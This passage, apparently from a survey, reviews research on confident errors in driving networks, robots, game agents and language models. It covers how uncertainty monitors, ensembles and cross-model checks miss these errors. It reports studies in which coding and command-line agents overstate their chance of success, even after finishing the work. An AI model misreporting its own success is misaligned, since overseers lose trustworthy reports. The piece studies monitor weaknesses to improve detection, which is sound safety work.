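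To find out how much better a request policy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two of them directly on the altered levels, which would not usually be possible before deployment. One received the game images and the other received the first agent's internal features:

| Input to the request policy | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
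| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. But the policy that used internal features had learned to request help near ledges, where many coins happened to be, and ignored the coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, because training kept only information immediately relevant to the reward. If they are right, no score based on the agent's action probabilities could react to a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features may have contained information about the coin that the request policy failed to use.

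The same group later tested the idea more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three sets of grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, for example by having harder levels or blocks of new colours, and each step under the expert's control carried a penalty. No method was best in more than three environments, and requesting the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so neither is a safe default.

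The result about internal features held up better. When Danesh and colleagues trained request policies directly on the test tasks, those given the raw observations outperformed those given only the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19 environments. They infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

Robots can make a similar mistake. In one of Lee and Har's simulated runs, the robot correctly picked up a bowl but placed it where the plate had been before it was moved. Uncertainty is sometimes high during such failures. In the set of tasks that includes this run, variation between sampled actions detected failures with an AUROC of 0.94. In another set with moved objects, where the policy succeeded only 21% of the time, the AUROC was 0.48. Changing the policy's weights slightly and measuring the resulting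 disagreement raised it to 0.64, which is still weak.

### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks become more confident as their inputs become less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for classifiers built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The argument runs as follows:

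1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every option is a linear function of the input.
2. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the scores change at a constant rate with distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing.
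4. The network converts the gap into a probability, which approaches 100%.

With two options and a gap of g between their scores, the favourite's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With two classes, softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73% when the scores differ by 1, 99.3% when they differ by 5 and 99.995% when they differ by 10. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem of high confidence far from the training data. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the difference between them, but the network becomes just as confident on inputs farther from the data.

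The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because it assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large and pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues do, however, cite many cases in which networks were highly confident about images unlike their training data. Such overconfidence is most relevant to driving networks that give each steering angle a probability, and it supports Michelmore and colleagues' advice not to rely on a single pass. A network that outputs only an angle gives no probability that could be too high. The theorem also doesn't cover the transformers behind most vision-language-action models and language model agents, because their attention layers are not linear within regions.

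Attackers can also craft inputs that make a model confidently wrong.

### Models that share a mistake

Ensembles can detect some of these errors, because separately trained networks may respond differently to an unfamiliar input. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles caught every failure in severe weather. But an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its networks make. If none of the training drives includes a car running a red light, every network may learn that crossing traffic always stops.

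Keller and colleagues note that the members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the planner's sampled paths spread out before one simulated collision, but the planner failed to predict some other dangerous situations, possibly because its training data covered them one-sidedly.

Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that epistemic uncertainty collapses as vision models get wider, and proposes that this happens because a large network acts like an average of many smaller ones. Suppose the steering angles of small networks have a variance of 9 square degrees on an unfamiliar road. If each large network behaves like the average of 100 independent small ones, the variance between large networks is only 0.09 square degrees, even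 though they have no more information about the road. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large models into diverse smaller ones.

Combining predictions can also hide disagreement between models. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes combining three models that predict where other road users will go, with each prediction weighted by the model's confidence. This can fail when one model is confident and wrong. For example, if two models predict a turn with a confidence of 0.3 each and the third wrongly predicts a straight path with 0.9, the third gets 60% of the weight. A monitor would still detect the conflict if it measured how far apart the three paths were before they were combined.

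Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair is extreme, but other models also agreed substantially on wrong answers, and more accurate models agreed more on them. Agreement may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is correct as models improve.

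Models sometimes make these shared errors with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the same wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence in it, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

### How reinforcement learning reduces entropy

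Reinforcement learning can make a language model more certain without making its certainty more informative, because it raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Suppose an agent can solve a task in two equally good ways and starts by choosing each half the time. If the first happens to earn more rewards early on, training makes it more likely, so the agent tries it more often and collects more rewards for it. Once the agent chooses it 99% of the time, the entropy of the choice has fallen from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, although the other way still works just as well.

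Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to correct solutions than to incorrect ones. Afterwards, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap between them had narrowed. So the training increased the model's confidence in wrong solutions and made confidence less useful for finding them. Entropy fell most on mathematics problems, but also fell on other kinds of prompt.

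Engineers can limit this effect by rewarding entropy during training. Overconfidence was milder when Jin and colleagues did this, and worse when they penalised entropy. In another run, they adjusted the reward to keep entropy near its original level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems was higher than with ordinary training. At least for this model, then, performance can improve without a loss of entropy.

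The same loss of entropy occurs in agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.1 would have raised far fewer alarms by the end of training, whether or not the agent had become safer. This problem mainly affects language model agents, since most of the driving networks and robot policies discussed here learned by imitation, but it could also affect a robot policy fine-tuned with rewards.

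An agent's stated confidence is not a reliable safety signal. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success before they attempted command-line tasks, and every model was overconfident, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* succeeded on 22–35% of their tasks and overestimated their success even when asked after finishing the work.

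### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even though it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found such cases as follows:

1. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts.
2. They asked each question again in a different context, for example after a message from a child who wanted help with a school project.
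3. If the answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy.
4. They set each threshold where it best separated wrong answers from right ones.

Even with these thresholds, 10–40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Semantic entropy doesn't solve this problem, because it removes uncertainty about wording, and here the model is certain of the wrong meaning.

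Further training to follow instructions made certainty less informative. About 20% of the original Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers. If an alarm is triggered by probabilities below a threshold, lowering the threshold would miss more of these errors, while raising it would reject more correct answers.

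*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors with other harmless prompts. When prompted for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and prompts, 3–14% of the questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly got wrong answers, and 9–43% of these errors were made with high certainty. If those rates were 10% and 30%, a model would make three high-certainty errors per 100 such questions.

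These tests measured short trivia answers instead of actions, and they used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. An agent could make the same kind of error by stating an airline's refund rule correctly when asked directly but applying a different rule in the middle of a long conversation. Vision-language-action models might have the same weakness because they are built on language models, but these tests did not include them. A network that only steers a car has no comparable store of facts.

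### What could catch a confident error

A monitor can look for unfamiliar observations, compare the system with a source of different information, or learn from past failures. The table gives the likely result for four confident errors, based on their causes and not on a direct test:

| Confident error | Novelty score | Different information | Detector trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's map shows road beyond the real edge | Only if the place looks unfamiliar | Yes, if another sensor detects the edge | If it has seen similar map errors |
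| A robot puts a bowl where the plate used to be | If its features register the move | Yes, if a separate system locates the plate | If it has seen similar placements |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder | Unlikely, since the folder looks ordinary | If the check doesn't repeat the misreading | Only if its features reflect the misreading |
| A model gives a wrong answer that it could have got right | Unlikely, since the question is ordinary | Often, if the other model knows the answer | Sometimes |

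#### Novelty

A novelty score does not depend on the system's confidence, which is why FIPER combines one with entropy. But the score can only detect changes that its inputs represent. Keller and colleagues warn of feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar scenes nearly the same internal features as familiar ones. The score is then low even though the scene is new.

Novelty is also a more useful signal on some tasks than on others. In Lee and Har's 12 simulated test sets, a score based on distance to familiar features had an AUROC of 0.95 on one set and 0.36 on another. The AUROC of random network distillation ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

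Engineers can instead train the network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, along with nearby variations chosen to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to give every option equal probability on these images. This also lowered its confidence on unrelated photographs, with about the same accuracy on the original task. But it may not help with a moved coin or plate, because such a scene looks much more like the training data than like noise.

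#### Different information

A check is most useful when its errors have different causes from the system's. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) mentions contradictions between radar and camera as a possible trigger in driving, and proposes comparing models trained in different ways. If a camera network misses a dark trailer against a dark sky, radar may still detect it. Neither sensor would help if the car detected the trailer but wrongly predicted that it would move away.

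For language models, the simplest check is to have a second model read the first one's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable each word of the answer is according to the second model. If the first model confidently gives the wrong year, the second may assign that year a low probability. On a broad set of exam questions, this signal beat the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

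How well this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. The formula given earlier for two correlated steps of a run also gives the chance that both models accept a false claim. When each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% if their errors are independent and 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 9.8% only to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%.

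*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found the same pattern in tests of 15 models on five sets of claims. The tests used probes, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from another company.

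Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found much less overlap between models' errors. Among questions that both models in a pair could answer but at least one got wrong, both got 9–16% wrong. If each model made 100 such errors, about 17 to 28 would be shared. A second model may therefore be better at catching lapses in recall than misconceptions that both models learned.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models to judge two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check found 30–78% of the shared errors in the models'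 answers, depending on the set of claims.

A second language model that reads the same transcript may misread the request in the same way. A tool that lists a folder's contents before deletion provides information the transcript lacks. For example, if the user asked the agent to remove old drafts and the folder contains signed contracts, the list shows the conflict no matter how confident both models are.

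#### Training on failures

A detector trained on failures can learn signs of error that the system's confidence does not reflect. SAFE does this for robots, and Cai and colleagues' risk score does it for dangerous reasoning. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to detect wrong answers, using a training set in which 65% of the errors were confident ones. The probe did 1–5% better on confident errors than existing methods, but still missed many of them.

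Training an agent to state its confidence more accurately has a different limit. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an agent that was rewarded when its stated confidence matched the outcome. On household tasks, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

Detectors can also depend on details of the failures used to train or test them. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar sets of claims and 0.64–0.66 on new ones. The CoinRun policy that asked for help near ledges has the same weakness. It did very well because many coins in the altered levels were on ledges. If the coins were moved to flat ground, it would probably ask for help in the wrong places.
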